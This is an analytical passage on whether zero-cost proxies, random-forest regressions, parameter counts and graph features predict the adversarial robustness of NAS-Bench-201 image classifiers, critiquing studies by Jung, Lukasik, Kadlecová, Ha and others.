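Jung and colleagues computed two scores for every architecture, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on 10 batches of 256 images and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They computed each score with random and with trained weights, on both training and test images, which gave eight measurements per architecture. They then calculated Kendall's tau between each measurement and robust accuracy under each attack at each size.

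Measurements on trained weights test how well the first-order argument works across architectures when applied to the network under attack. They are not proxies, because they require the training that a proxy is supposed to save. If the trained network's Jacobian norm fails to predict robustness at some attack size but the untrained network's norm succeeds, that success would need another explanation. For example, the untrained norm might reflect whether the network contains an operation that also affects robustness.

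Jung and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian norm correlates well with the rankings under FGSM, and with those under the other attacks when the attack is small. At larger sizes the correlation disappears, most clearly for APGD. The Hessian eigenvalue follows much the same pattern.

They present the correlations as a heat map without printed values. Their written conclusion does not distinguish between random and trained weights, so it is not a finding about untrained networks alone. It supports the weaker claim that Jacobian and Hessian measurements, as a group, are informative about how networks with standard training perform under weak attacks. The heat map has a column for clean accuracy but no row for parameter count or any other measure of size, so it does not allow a comparison with size, the predictor that takes the least computation.

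In principle the Hessian should have done better than the Jacobian against large attacks. The second-order expansion of the loss is

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives with respect to the pixels. If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$, the squared length of $\delta$ is $\epsilon^2 d$, and curvature can add at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \lambda \epsilon^2 d$ to the loss, with $\lambda$ the largest eigenvalue. On CIFAR-10 that is 0.024$\lambda$ at 1/255 and 1.5$\lambda$ at 8/255. An attack eight times as large has eight times the first-order effect and up to 64 times the second-order effect, so curvature ought to count for more as attacks grow. Jung and colleagues saw no such advantage.

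One possible reason is that they measured a different curvature from the one in their theory. They justify the score with a theoretical result about the Hessian with respect to the input, but they computed it with an approximation from a software tool that analyses the loss as a function of the weights. If the eigenvalues are those of the weight Hessian, the expansion above does not apply to them. That leaves only the looser argument from flat minima, which is weak for untrained networks.

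### Why the correlation fades as attacks grow

Networks with standard training have hardly any defence against a strong attack. The architectures that local search chose for clean accuracy classify 94.65% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 18.74% after an APGD attack of size 1/255. A larger attack includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the true accuracy at 8/255 cannot be higher, and for most networks it is very low. When two networks have robust accuracies of 0.1% and 0.2%, their order depends on ten images out of 10,000. No proxy could predict a ranking based largely on such differences, so a tau near zero here is not evidence against the proxy.

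A network that gives every image the same label classifies 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks of any size, because its answer never changes. Once strong attacks push the working networks below 10%, these constant networks rank above them. A low Jacobian norm would then predict a high robust-accuracy ranking for networks that cannot classify images.

The other cause is that the linear approximation stops holding as attacks get larger. A ReLU network is linear only within a region where no unit switches on or off, and a larger attack crosses more of these boundaries. The gradient at the original image then poorly predicts the loss at the edge of the permitted range. Of the gradient attacks, only FGSM relies on that gradient alone, which fits the finding that the Jacobian norm stays correlated with accuracy under FGSM but not under the others. FGSM is also the weaker attack, so more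 networks keep some accuracy under it and more differences remain to be ranked. APGD both leaves the least accuracy and departs furthest from the linear approximation, and the published correlations do not separate the two effects.

Very small attacks have the opposite problem, because robust accuracy at 0.1/255 hardly differs from clean accuracy. Sizes in between are informative because they separate robust networks from merely accurate ones without defeating all of them. For APGD on these networks, 1/255 is in that range, since the accurate architectures score 18.74% and the most robust one scores 54.02%. Most of the sizes in the dataset are larger, from 2/255 to 8/255, and these networks were never trained against attacks.

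## Fifteen proxies combined in one regression

Neither the Jacobian norm nor the Hessian eigenvalue predicts robustness to stronger attacks on its own. Several weak proxies might still predict it together, if each captures something different about the architecture. Lukasik and colleagues tested this on the same 6,466 networks and attack results by combining the Jacobian norm and the Hessian eigenvalue with 13 other proxies: jacov, nwot, epe-nas, grad-norm, snip, grasp, fisher, synflow, zen, plain, l2-norm, and the parameter and operation counts. The Hessian eigenvalue is available only for CIFAR-10, so the other two datasets have at most 14 proxies.

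They first compared each score with accuracy separately. Across the three datasets, jacov, nwot and the simple baselines (the two counts, l2-norm and plain) had the highest rank correlations with accuracy, especially under FGSM. The correlations were lower under PGD than under FGSM, and lowest under APGD. Zen had the lowest correlation with every kind of accuracy.

Within one attack, the correlations stayed steady as the attack size grew. This is surprising because Jung and colleagues found that the correlation of the Jacobian norm disappears at larger sizes for every attack except FGSM. The difference may arise partly because Lukasik and colleagues plot absolute values of Kendall's tau, so a correlation that changes from 0.4 to −0.4 looks unchanged. Such a reversal is plausible on CIFAR-10, where the networks that ignore their input rank near the top under strong attacks.

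### How the forest predicts accuracy

Lukasik and colleagues combined the scores with a random forest, a regression method built from decision trees. A tree splits the training networks into two groups at a threshold on one proxy, for example "jacov above 2,000". Each split uses the proxy and threshold that most reduce the squared error, and the resulting groups are split repeatedly in the same way. For a new network, the tree predicts the average accuracy of the group the network falls into. The forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a different random resample of the training networks.

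The forest had 100 trees and otherwise default settings. Lukasik and colleagues fitted it on 80% of the networks, about 5,170, and tested it on the remaining 1,290 or so, separately for clean accuracy and for accuracy under each attack at 1/255. Then they repeated the fit with only the proxy that had mattered most in the full forest. The table gives the test R-squared of both versions.

| Dataset | Proxies | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
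|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Top one | 0.84 (jacov) | 0.41 (snip) | −0.31 (jacov) | 0.002 (jacov) | 0.16 (snip) |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Top one | 0.74 (nwot) | 0.12 (snip) | 0.09 (nwot) | 0.28 (nwot) | −0.004 (jacov) |
| ImageNet16-120 | All | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet16-120 | Top one | 0.61 (jacov) | −0.003 (jacov) | 0.58 (jacov) | 0.64 (jacov) | 0.44 (jacov) |

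An R-squared of 0.97 means that the typical prediction error is about 17% of the standard deviation of accuracy across networks. At 0.65, it is about 59%. Lukasik and colleagues conclude from these results that one proxy is enough to predict clean accuracy, while predicting robustness takes several. They repeat this conclusion in the abstract of the journal version, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2024.

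### What a negative R-squared means here

The value of −0.31 for jacov under PGD means that the forest's squared errors add up to 31% more than if it had predicted the average accuracy every time. A forest with default settings uses a proxy even when the proxy is useless, so it can score below zero, whereas a model that left the proxy out should score about zero. The single-proxy results therefore understate how useful the proxies are.

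In scikit-learn, the standard Python library for such models, a tree by default keeps splitting until each final group contains a single training network. If the tree has only one proxy to split on, its prediction for a new network is the accuracy of the training network with the nearest proxy value. If the proxy is pure noise, that training network is effectively picked at random, so the expected squared error is twice the variance of the accuracies and R-squared is −1.

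Averaging many trees reduces the damage. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the networks, so different trees copy different neighbours. The nearest neighbour supplies the prediction in 63% of trees, the second nearest in 23%, the third in 9%, and so on. The squares of these shares add up to 0.46, so a pure-noise proxy should score about

$$R^2 \approx 1 - (1 + 0.46) = -0.46$$

By this measure, jacov does contain a little information about PGD accuracy. If a proxy explains a share $s$ of the variance through a smooth curve and the rest is scatter, the forest's R-squared is roughly $1 - 1.46(1 - s)$. Solving for $s$ on CIFAR-10 gives about 0.89 for clean accuracy, 0.60 for FGSM, 0.42 for Square, 0.32 for APGD and 0.10 for PGD. These rough estimates assume that the default settings were scikit-learn's. They still leave a wide gap between one proxy and fifteen under PGD and APGD, so the main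 conclusion for CIFAR-10 holds. But a smoother model would probably have given the single proxies higher R-squared values.

Clean accuracy may also be easy to predict because networks whose cells have most of their edges cut score far below the rest. R-squared weighs errors by their square, so a few such failures can dominate it. Suppose 5% of networks score 10% and the rest lie around 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points. A proxy that only separated the failures from the rest would have an R-squared of 0.99. Under attack, the working networks' accuracies spread over a wide range and the failures no longer stand apart on CIFAR-10, so separating them raises R-squared much less.

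Jacov seems to work partly this way. *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features* (Kadlecová, Lukasik et al., 2024) grouped the NAS-Bench-201 networks by the number of convolutions in the cell. Jacov's Spearman correlation with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 among cells with one convolution and zero among cells with five. A designer looking for a good network would be choosing mostly among cells with many convolutions.

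### The other two datasets

The CIFAR-100 results resemble those on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet16-120 results do not fit the conclusion well. There, jacov alone predicts robustness to APGD, the strongest gradient attack, slightly better (0.64) than clean accuracy (0.61), which it was designed to predict. It reaches 0.58 under PGD. With all proxies, robustness to FGSM is the easiest to predict on CIFAR-10 and the hardest on ImageNet16-120.

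It isn't clear why. A failed network that always gives the same answer scores under 1% on ImageNet16-120, which has 120 classes, so it stays near the bottom when an attack lowers the other networks' accuracy. That would help a proxy that recognises failed networks, but it should also help under FGSM, where jacov scores −0.003.

R-squared also doesn't show the direction of a relationship, and neither do the absolute correlations. A forest can predict well by learning that a high jacov score goes with low robust accuracy, in which case a designer who picks high scores would tend to get less robust networks.

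Lukasik and colleagues also trained forests to predict clean and robust accuracy together, and the R-squared values look better. On CIFAR-10, the joint score for clean accuracy and PGD is 0.81, compared with 0.65 for PGD alone. The joint score is almost certainly an average of the separate scores for clean accuracy (0.97) and PGD (0.65), whose mean is 0.81. All twelve joint scores lie within about 0.01 of the mean of the two separate ones. Predicting both accuracies together therefore did not make robustness more predictable.

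### Which proxies the forest relies on

Lukasik and colleagues ranked the proxies by Gini importance, the total reduction in squared error from a proxy's splits. In the forests that predict robust accuracy alone, jacov ranked first in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack, snip in three and nwot in two. Jacov and nwot also came first for clean accuracy. In the joint forests, the five most important proxies on CIFAR-10 differed from attack to attack, while on ImageNet16-120 the order was the same for all four attacks.

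Lukasik and colleagues warn that correlated proxies make the comparison unreliable, so this result may not show that jacov measures something about robustness. If a forest receives two identical copies of a proxy, each split uses one copy or the other at random, so each gets about half the importance it would have had alone. If one copy is slightly noisier, the forest uses the cleaner one for nearly all the early splits, and the noisier one appears almost worthless even though it could replace the cleaner one with little loss in accuracy.

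That is roughly what happened when they took the top proxy away and fitted the joint forests again:

| Dataset | Clean and FGSM, all proxies | Without the top proxy | Clean and PGD, all proxies | Without the top proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the remaining proxies contain nearly all the information that the top one supplied. On ImageNet16-120, the joint score drops by 0.07. Because the joint score is the average of the clean and PGD scores, those two scores fell by a total of about 0.14.

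Permutation importance instead measures how much worse the predictions get when one proxy's values are shuffled among the networks. If two proxies are identical, shuffling one leaves the other intact, so both can look less important than they are. Lukasik and colleagues found that this measure gives a more mixed order and makes zen more important. Zen has the lowest rank correlation with every accuracy, so its value to the forest must come from a relationship that isn't a simple ranking, or from what it adds to other proxies. For instance, it may help distinguish architectures that look the same on the other scores.

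The ranking of proxies also depends on the search space. Kadlecová and colleagues used a third measure of importance, Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs. Their forests predicted clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and took descriptions of the cell as inputs alongside the proxies. On NAS-Bench-201, jacov came first in all 50 repetitions. On NAS-Bench-101 and on NAS-Bench-301, a benchmark for the DARTS search space, it wasn't among the top ten. The images and the task were the same in all three, so jacov's importance on NAS-Bench-201 depends a good deal on which architectures that space contains.

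### The cost of 5,170 labels

*GreenFactory* (2025), which also combines zero-cost proxies to estimate performance, points out that an architecture search that fully trains every candidate may use up the energy it was supposed to save. The forest reintroduces this energy use, because fitting it requires 5,170 networks that have been trained and attacked.

On CIFAR-10, training one network for 200 passes over the 50,000 training images takes 10 million image gradients. The 40-step PGD attack on the test images adds 400,000 for each attack size. Training 5,170 networks and attacking them at one size therefore takes about 54 billion gradients. The forest then predicts the robustness of the remaining 1,290 networks without training or attacking them.

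A designer with that many results would hardly need the random forest. Because the split is random, there is an 80% chance that the most robust architecture in the whole space is already among the trained ones, and a 99% chance that at least one of the best three is. The study's R-squared values measure how much information about robustness the fifteen proxies contain when labels are plentiful, not how well a designer would do with a few dozen trained networks or none.

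### Measuring robustness or recognising the architecture

A more basic objection is that the fifteen numbers may be enough to identify a network's cell. The cell completely determines the architecture, which in turn determines robust accuracy, apart from chance in training. The forest could then predict a network's robustness from the known results of similar cells, even if none of the fifteen numbers measured anything related to attacks.

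NAS-Bench-201 makes this prediction easy. A cell has only six edges, and a 3×3 convolution has about nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution, so the parameter count is enough to work out exactly how many convolutions of each kind the cell contains. Other proxies can add information about how the operations connect. Each cell also has 24 neighbours that differ from it in a single operation, since each of the six edges has four alternatives. The training set covers 80% of the space, so the forest has usually been trained on the robustness of many of a test network's neighbours.

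One check is to train the same forest on a plain description of the cell, without any measurements, and compare the results. If the description predicts robustness as well as the proxies do, computing gradients and activations in an untrained network has added nothing. A second check is to reduce the number of labels. With only a few dozen trained networks, most test networks have no close match whose robustness the forest can copy, so a score that measures something related to robustness should lose less accuracy than one that only identifies the cell.

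Kadlecová and colleagues made both comparisons. They fitted random forests on 32, 128 or 1,024 networks to predict CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM and PGD from 13 proxies, leaving out the Jacobian norm and the Hessian eigenvalue. As alternative inputs, they used two descriptions taken directly from the cell, a one-hot code for the operation on each edge and graph features such as operation counts and path lengths. They repeated each fit 50 times. NAS-Bench-201 has only 6,466 distinct networks, but their version had 9,445, so it must include duplicates, which would make prediction slightly easier for every method.

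The table shows the average Kendall's tau between predicted and actual accuracy under PGD at 1/255.

| Input to the forest | 32 networks | 128 networks | 1,024 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| One-hot code, parameter and operation counts | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 13 proxies | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Graph features | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Proxies, graph features and one-hot code | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

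With 32 labels, the proxies do much better than the one-hot code, putting 67% of pairs in the right order compared with about 60%. So the proxies do more than identify each architecture, because identity is of little use when the forest has been trained on so few architectures. However, two of the thirteen proxies, the parameter and operation counts, account for much of this lead. Adding them to the code raises its tau from 0.19 to 0.28.

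The one-hot code is also a weak baseline. It describes the cell completely, but in a form that a forest uses poorly. To learn that three convolutions in a row behave differently from three side by side, a tree has to identify each arrangement separately, and 32 examples are far too few for that. The graph features encode such differences directly. They perform about as well as the proxies at 32 labels, where the difference of 0.02 is smaller than the variation between repetitions, and clearly better at 128 and 1,024.

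This is fairly strong evidence that the proxies help predict PGD accuracy mostly through information about the cell's structure, which is available without drawing any random weights. Identifying cells would be enough to explain the R-squared values in the larger study, though this evidence doesn't show that the forest in that study worked that way.

The same pattern holds at other attack sizes. At 0.1/255, the proxies reach a tau of 0.69 with 32 labelled networks and 0.80 with 1,024, almost the same as for clean accuracy (0.69 and 0.81). At 0.5/255, tau drops to 0.35 and 0.55. With 32 labelled networks, the proxies therefore order about 85% of pairs correctly by clean accuracy, but only about two-thirds by accuracy under a modest attack of 0.5/255.

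The graph features don't explain all of the proxies' contribution. With 1,024 labels, adding the proxies to the graph features raises tau from 0.67 to 0.70, and the variation between repetitions is only about 0.01. Kadlecová and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for similar gains in their work on accuracy. Their features may leave out some structural properties, or a network's performance may depend partly on how information flows through it or how training proceeds, which can't be determined from the cell alone.

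## Parameter counts and other properties that need no weights

If proxies predict robustness mainly through the structure of the cell, they need to be compared with structural measurements that involve no gradients. The simplest of these is the parameter count. A gradient-based proxy is worth its extra computation only if it predicts robustness better than the parameter count does.

### Size as a baseline

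In *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023) compared the two counts with the usual proxies while testing their own new proxy. For standard training, they used the published accuracies of NAS-Bench-201 networks. For adversarial training, they trained 500 random architectures from the same space on images attacked with seven-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives Spearman's rho on CIFAR-10.

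| Score | Clean, standard training | FGSM at 8/255, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training | AutoAttack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.747 | 0.756 | 0.678 | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| Operation count | 0.726 | 0.753 | 0.670 | 0.418 | 0.365 |
| synflow | 0.777 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.420 | 0.383 |
| grad-norm | 0.637 | 0.760 | 0.659 | 0.400 | 0.405 |
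| grasp | 0.551 | 0.657 | 0.470 | 0.341 | 0.397 |
| nwot | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.600 | 0.381 | 0.280 |

Under FGSM, synflow is 0.02 ahead of the parameter count. If the scores and accuracies were roughly normally distributed, the parameter count would order about 78% of pairs of networks correctly, and synflow about 79%. After adversarial training, the parameter count would order about 65% of pairs correctly under PGD.

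For adversarially trained networks, the parameter count has an average rho of 0.401, grad-norm 0.400 and synflow 0.399 across the ten accuracy measures that Ha and colleagues used. With 500 networks, a rho of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the order of these leading scores is unreliable.

One exception is grad-norm, which after standard training predicts clean accuracy worse than size does but FGSM accuracy slightly better. On CIFAR-100, its advantage under FGSM at 4/255 is large (0.789 against 0.654). Grad-norm may therefore contain some information about FGSM accuracy that size lacks. The advantage doesn't carry over to PGD after adversarial training.

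Parameter count and operation count are almost the same measurement in this search space, because a convolution's operation count is its parameter count times the number of image positions it covers, and the skeleton fixes that number for every architecture.

A small lead over size can still hide useful information. Whether synflow adds anything depends on its partial correlation with robustness, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for size. With $s$ for synflow, $r$ for robust accuracy and $p$ for the parameter count, it is

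$$\rho_{sr \cdot p} = \frac{\rho_{sr} - \rho_{sp}\,\rho_{rp}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{sp}^2)(1 - \rho_{rp}^2)}}$$

Ha and colleagues report each score's correlation with accuracy, but not the scores' correlations with one another. Their comparison shows that synflow alone ranks networks hardly better than parameter count does, but not that synflow is redundant once parameter count is known. For example, if the two had a rho of 0.9 with each other, synflow's partial correlation with accuracy under FGSM, controlling for parameter count, would be 0.34, even though the two raw correlations with accuracy differ by only 0.02.

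### Networks of equal size

Jung and colleagues found that larger networks in NAS-Bench-201 are generally more robust. They also looked at the 408 distinct architectures in that space whose cells contain exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. These networks all have the same parameter count, but their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all attacks and attack sizes, ranges from 20% to 41% according to the paper's abstract (21% to 40% in the main text).

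A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose three small networks have robust accuracies of 10, 20 and 30%, three medium ones 20, 30 and 40%, and three large ones 30, 40 and 50%. Spearman's rho between size and robustness is 0.70, close to the figure for FGSM. Yet robust accuracy varies by 20 points among networks of the same size, which is as large as the difference between the small and large networks' averages.

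Six edges allow only 28 combinations of 1×1 and 3×3 convolution counts, so the 6,466 networks come in 28 sizes, with about 230 networks per size on average. Size can't be used to rank networks of the same size, and a designer with a fixed memory budget would be choosing among those.

The 20 most robust of the 408 networks have similar structures. Most stack their two convolutions, so that the second takes the output of the first as its input. None has a convolution on the edge directly from the cell's input to its output, although a skip connection there does not seem to reduce robustness. Jung and colleagues suggest that stacking convolutions improves robustness, and they call this a first observation.

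A smaller network is sometimes more robust. Jung and colleagues found that replacing one 3×3 convolution with average pooling in the architecture with the best clean accuracy raised mean robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. This fits an earlier finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that networks with average pooling are more robust.

### Why more parameters could help

To resist attacks, a network has to label each image correctly under every permitted change, not just in its original form. This can require a more complicated boundary between classes, and so more parameters. Madry and colleagues (2018) found such an effect when they adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. According to Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), robust accuracy in these experiments jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters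 and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

Bubeck and Sellke prove a related result about smoothness. They measure it by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the Euclidean length of the change in its input. Suppose a function $f$ with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples, each with $d$ inputs and a label between −1 and 1. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, the variance in the labels that the inputs don't determine. If the mean squared training error is below $\sigma^2$ by at least $\varepsilon$, then with high probability, and up to logarithmic factors,

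$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting the data at all takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting it smoothly takes about $nd$. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The function depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The labels contain some noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average on most inputs:

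$$\Pr\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2\, e^{-d t^2 / (2 c L^2)}$$

The proof starts with a single fixed function and random labels of −1 and 1. A smooth function on high-dimensional inputs is nearly constant, so it can't often match both labels, and the probability that it fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. With $N$ candidate functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most $N$ times as large, which is still tiny unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A family with $p$ parameters behaves like a collection of $N$ functions where $\log N$ is about $p$, so fitting the data requires $L$ to be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

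For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 inputs, $nd$ is about 154 million. A network with one million parameters has $\sqrt{nd/p} \approx 12$, and quadrupling the parameters halves this. The theorem is useful for showing how the minimum Lipschitz constant changes with network size, but the minimum itself is too low to be informative. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) quotes the original constants, which include a factor of 1/512. This factor reduces the 12 to about 0.02, and a logarithmic term lowers it further. If images have length 1, two of them are at most 2 apart, so any function that outputs −1 for one and 1 for the other already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, which is well above the theorem's minimum.

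When every architecture trains on the same images, $n$ and $d$ are constant and the minimum depends only on $p$. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect larger networks to be more robust, but it doesn't distinguish between networks of equal size. A large network may also be far above its minimum.

The theorem applies only indirectly to attacks on image classifiers, because it concerns regression, Euclidean distance and the fit to the training data, while robust accuracy concerns classification, per-pixel limits and test images. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large network. They call their comparison with the MNIST results highly speculative. Because real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives a requirement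 of one to ten million parameters. The good networks in the experiments had between 200,000 and 3 million parameters.

Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions of the law for inputs that don't satisfy isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers functions with several outputs, such as classifiers.

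Scaling studies measure the effect of size directly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained eight WideResNets (wide residual networks) with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. For images of a given quality, they modelled the loss as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

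where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters reduce only the first term, so their benefit runs out unless the data grows too. With good synthetic images, the best use of a larger computing budget was to increase the model and the dataset at roughly the same rate.

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous best result. One of their models beat the previous best model by 1 point with the same computing budget and about a third of the size. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer match their original labels, even to people.

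Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that more training data improves certified robustness less and less if the model doesn't grow. Certified robustness means that a proof guarantees no attack of a given size can change the label.

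These studies are evidence that size contributes to robustness when networks from one family vary widely in size and are adversarially trained. The networks in NAS-Bench-201 vary much less in size, and most published results on them come from standard training. Among these networks, size may predict robustness partly because those whose cells have few convolutions classify poorly even without an attack.

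### Where the parameters sit

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied how parameters were distributed within one design. They started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five residual blocks each, and gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks. They adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them with 20-step PGD.

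Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than those with over 80 million. Robust accuracy varied by about 6 points among the networks with about 20 million parameters. The standard design ranked 45th of 125. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half the standard number of parameters. All of the top five had only 1 or 3 blocks in the last stage.

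Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. Reducing its width factor from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy to around 54%, from about 52% for the standard network. Removing the last stage lowered robust accuracy by about 2 points.

Huang and colleagues then scaled the narrowed design up and down while keeping its proportions:

| Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) |
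|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.61 | 50.90 |
| 4.27 | 84.31 | 54.07 |
| 17.05 | 87.00 | 54.99 |
| 38.33 | 87.68 | 55.33 |
| 68.12 | 88.12 | 55.35 |

The first fourfold increase in parameters adds 3.2 points of robust accuracy, and the remaining sixteenfold increase adds only 1.3. Robust accuracy rises with size across all five networks, but moving parameters between stages in a network with about 20 million parameters changes it more than growing the network from 1 million to 68 million does.

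The gain from a narrow last stage also holds under AutoAttack but is smaller. With one common method of adversarial training, the narrowed network scored 50.03%, compared with 49.18% for an ordinary WideResNet of nearly the same size. With a second method, TRADES, the scores were 53.46% and 51.83%. Training with 500,000 additional images raised both networks above 60%, a much larger effect than that of the layout.

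Parameter count predicts robustness even less well across different architecture families. Huang and colleagues applied the same rule to a network from the DARTS search space. This cut its parameters from 6.58 million to 2.53 million and raised its best PGD accuracy from 54.23% to 55.01%. A conventional WideResNet with 66 million parameters reached 53.09%. We use PGD figures here because the AutoAttack entries for the reduced DARTS network are identical to those for a different network in the same table, which may be a copying error.

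Later work gives some support for the advantage of a small last stage. *RobArch* (2023) recommends 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks for a network with four stages. It also reports that combining the individually best settings doesn't produce the best network, so adding up separate rules about depth and width may not predict robustness well.

Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on random weights. For a network with $n$ fully connected layers of widths $h_0, \dots, h_n$ and normally distributed weights of standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in layer $j$, they bound the expected Lipschitz constant by

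$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \left( \sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j} \right) \sigma_j$$

He initialisation sets $\sigma_j = \sqrt{2/h_{j-1}}$, so if all layers are equally wide, each factor in the bound is $2\sqrt{2}$, whatever the width. The bound therefore doesn't explain the effect of width in an untrained network. If $\sigma_j were instead held constant, wider layers would raise the bound, which would suggest that large networks are less robust. Under He initialisation the bound still grows with depth, reaching about 33,000 for ten layers, but as an upper bound it can be far above the true value. Better evidence comes from measurements after training, in which networks with a smaller last stage had smaller changes in output under attack.

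Robustness also did not rise consistently with parameter count among the DARTS networks that Ha and colleagues tested. They used seven search methods to produce networks with 3.6 to 5.5 million parameters and trained them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Kendall's tau between reported size and FGSM accuracy is −0.14. The most robust network, which their own proxy selected, was also the largest, and tau is −0.6 without it. Seven networks are too few for a firm conclusion, especially as the accuracies are averages over three searches and some varied by several points.

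### Features of the architecture graph

Kadlecová and colleagues use graph features to describe how a network's operations are arranged, which the parameter count leaves out. The features are the number of times each operation occurs, the number of edges entering or leaving a node, and the lengths of the shortest and longest paths from the cell's input to its output. Each path length and edge count is computed separately for every subset of permitted operations.

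Two cells can have the same parameter count but differ in the length of their longest path made up only of convolutions. For example, if each cell has two 3×3 convolutions, that length is 2 when one convolution follows the other and 1 when they lie on separate paths. Jung and colleagues noticed this difference among the 408 networks of equal size.

In random forests that predict accuracy under PGD, graph features overtake the 13 proxies as the number of labelled networks grows, at attack sizes of 0.1/255 and 0.5/255 as well as 1/255. At 0.5/255, the graph features' tau rises from 0.32 with 32 labelled networks to 0.63 with 1,024, while the proxies' tau rises from 0.35 to 0.55. At 0.1/255, tau rises from 0.64 to 0.82 for the graph features and from 0.69 to 0.80 for the proxies.

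Adding the parameter and operation counts to the graph features changes tau at 1/255 by at most 0.01, as expected, since the features already include the number of convolutions. The graph features take well under a second per network to compute, but a forest needs labels to learn how to rank architectures from them, while a single proxy or the parameter count can rank architectures without labels. The fair baseline for a proxy is therefore the parameter count when there are no labels and the graph features when there are a few dozen or more.

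### What random weights add

Some proxies amount to counts of the cell's operations. Kadlecová and colleagues found that l2-norm takes a single value for all NAS-Bench-201 networks with the same number of convolutions, regardless of kernel size. The initialisation explains this. A $k \times k$ convolution with $C$ channels in and out has $k^2C^2$ weights, and He initialisation gives each a variance of $2/(k^2C)$. The expected squared norm is therefore

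$$k^2C^2 \cdot \frac{2}{k^2C} = 2C$$

The kernel size cancels, so adding up the norms of the layers simply counts the convolutions.

Nwot has a similar dependence. Kadlecová and colleagues observed that its score rises with the number of convolutions, and the formula shows one reason. For a batch of $B$ images,

$$\log |K| = B \log N_A + \log \left| K / N_A \right|$$

where $N_A$ is the number of ReLU units. In NAS-Bench-201 every convolution brings its own ReLUs, so more convolutions mean a larger $N_A$. Doubling the number of units adds about 89 to the score for a batch of 128 images, even if the units separate the images no better than before.

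Adding other proxies to the graph features can improve predictions. For clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, adding only the proxies that use data raised tau from 0.63 to 0.69 with 32 labels, and from 0.83 to 0.84 with 1,024. Kadlecová and colleagues also tested a graph neural network that learns directly from the cell's layout. Giving it proxies or graph features as extra inputs did not improve its predictions of robust accuracy, except with the weakest attack and the smallest training set.

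Measurements that use images may have an advantage over any count because they can rank architectures differently for each dataset. Jung and colleagues found that the rankings of architectures under FGSM are positively correlated between their three datasets, but under the multi-step attacks the correlation is close to zero or even negative. If two datasets give the same order for only half of all pairs of architectures, a fixed ranking, such as one by parameter count, can order at most 75% of pairs correctly on average across the two, because it is wrong for one dataset on every pair whose order differs.

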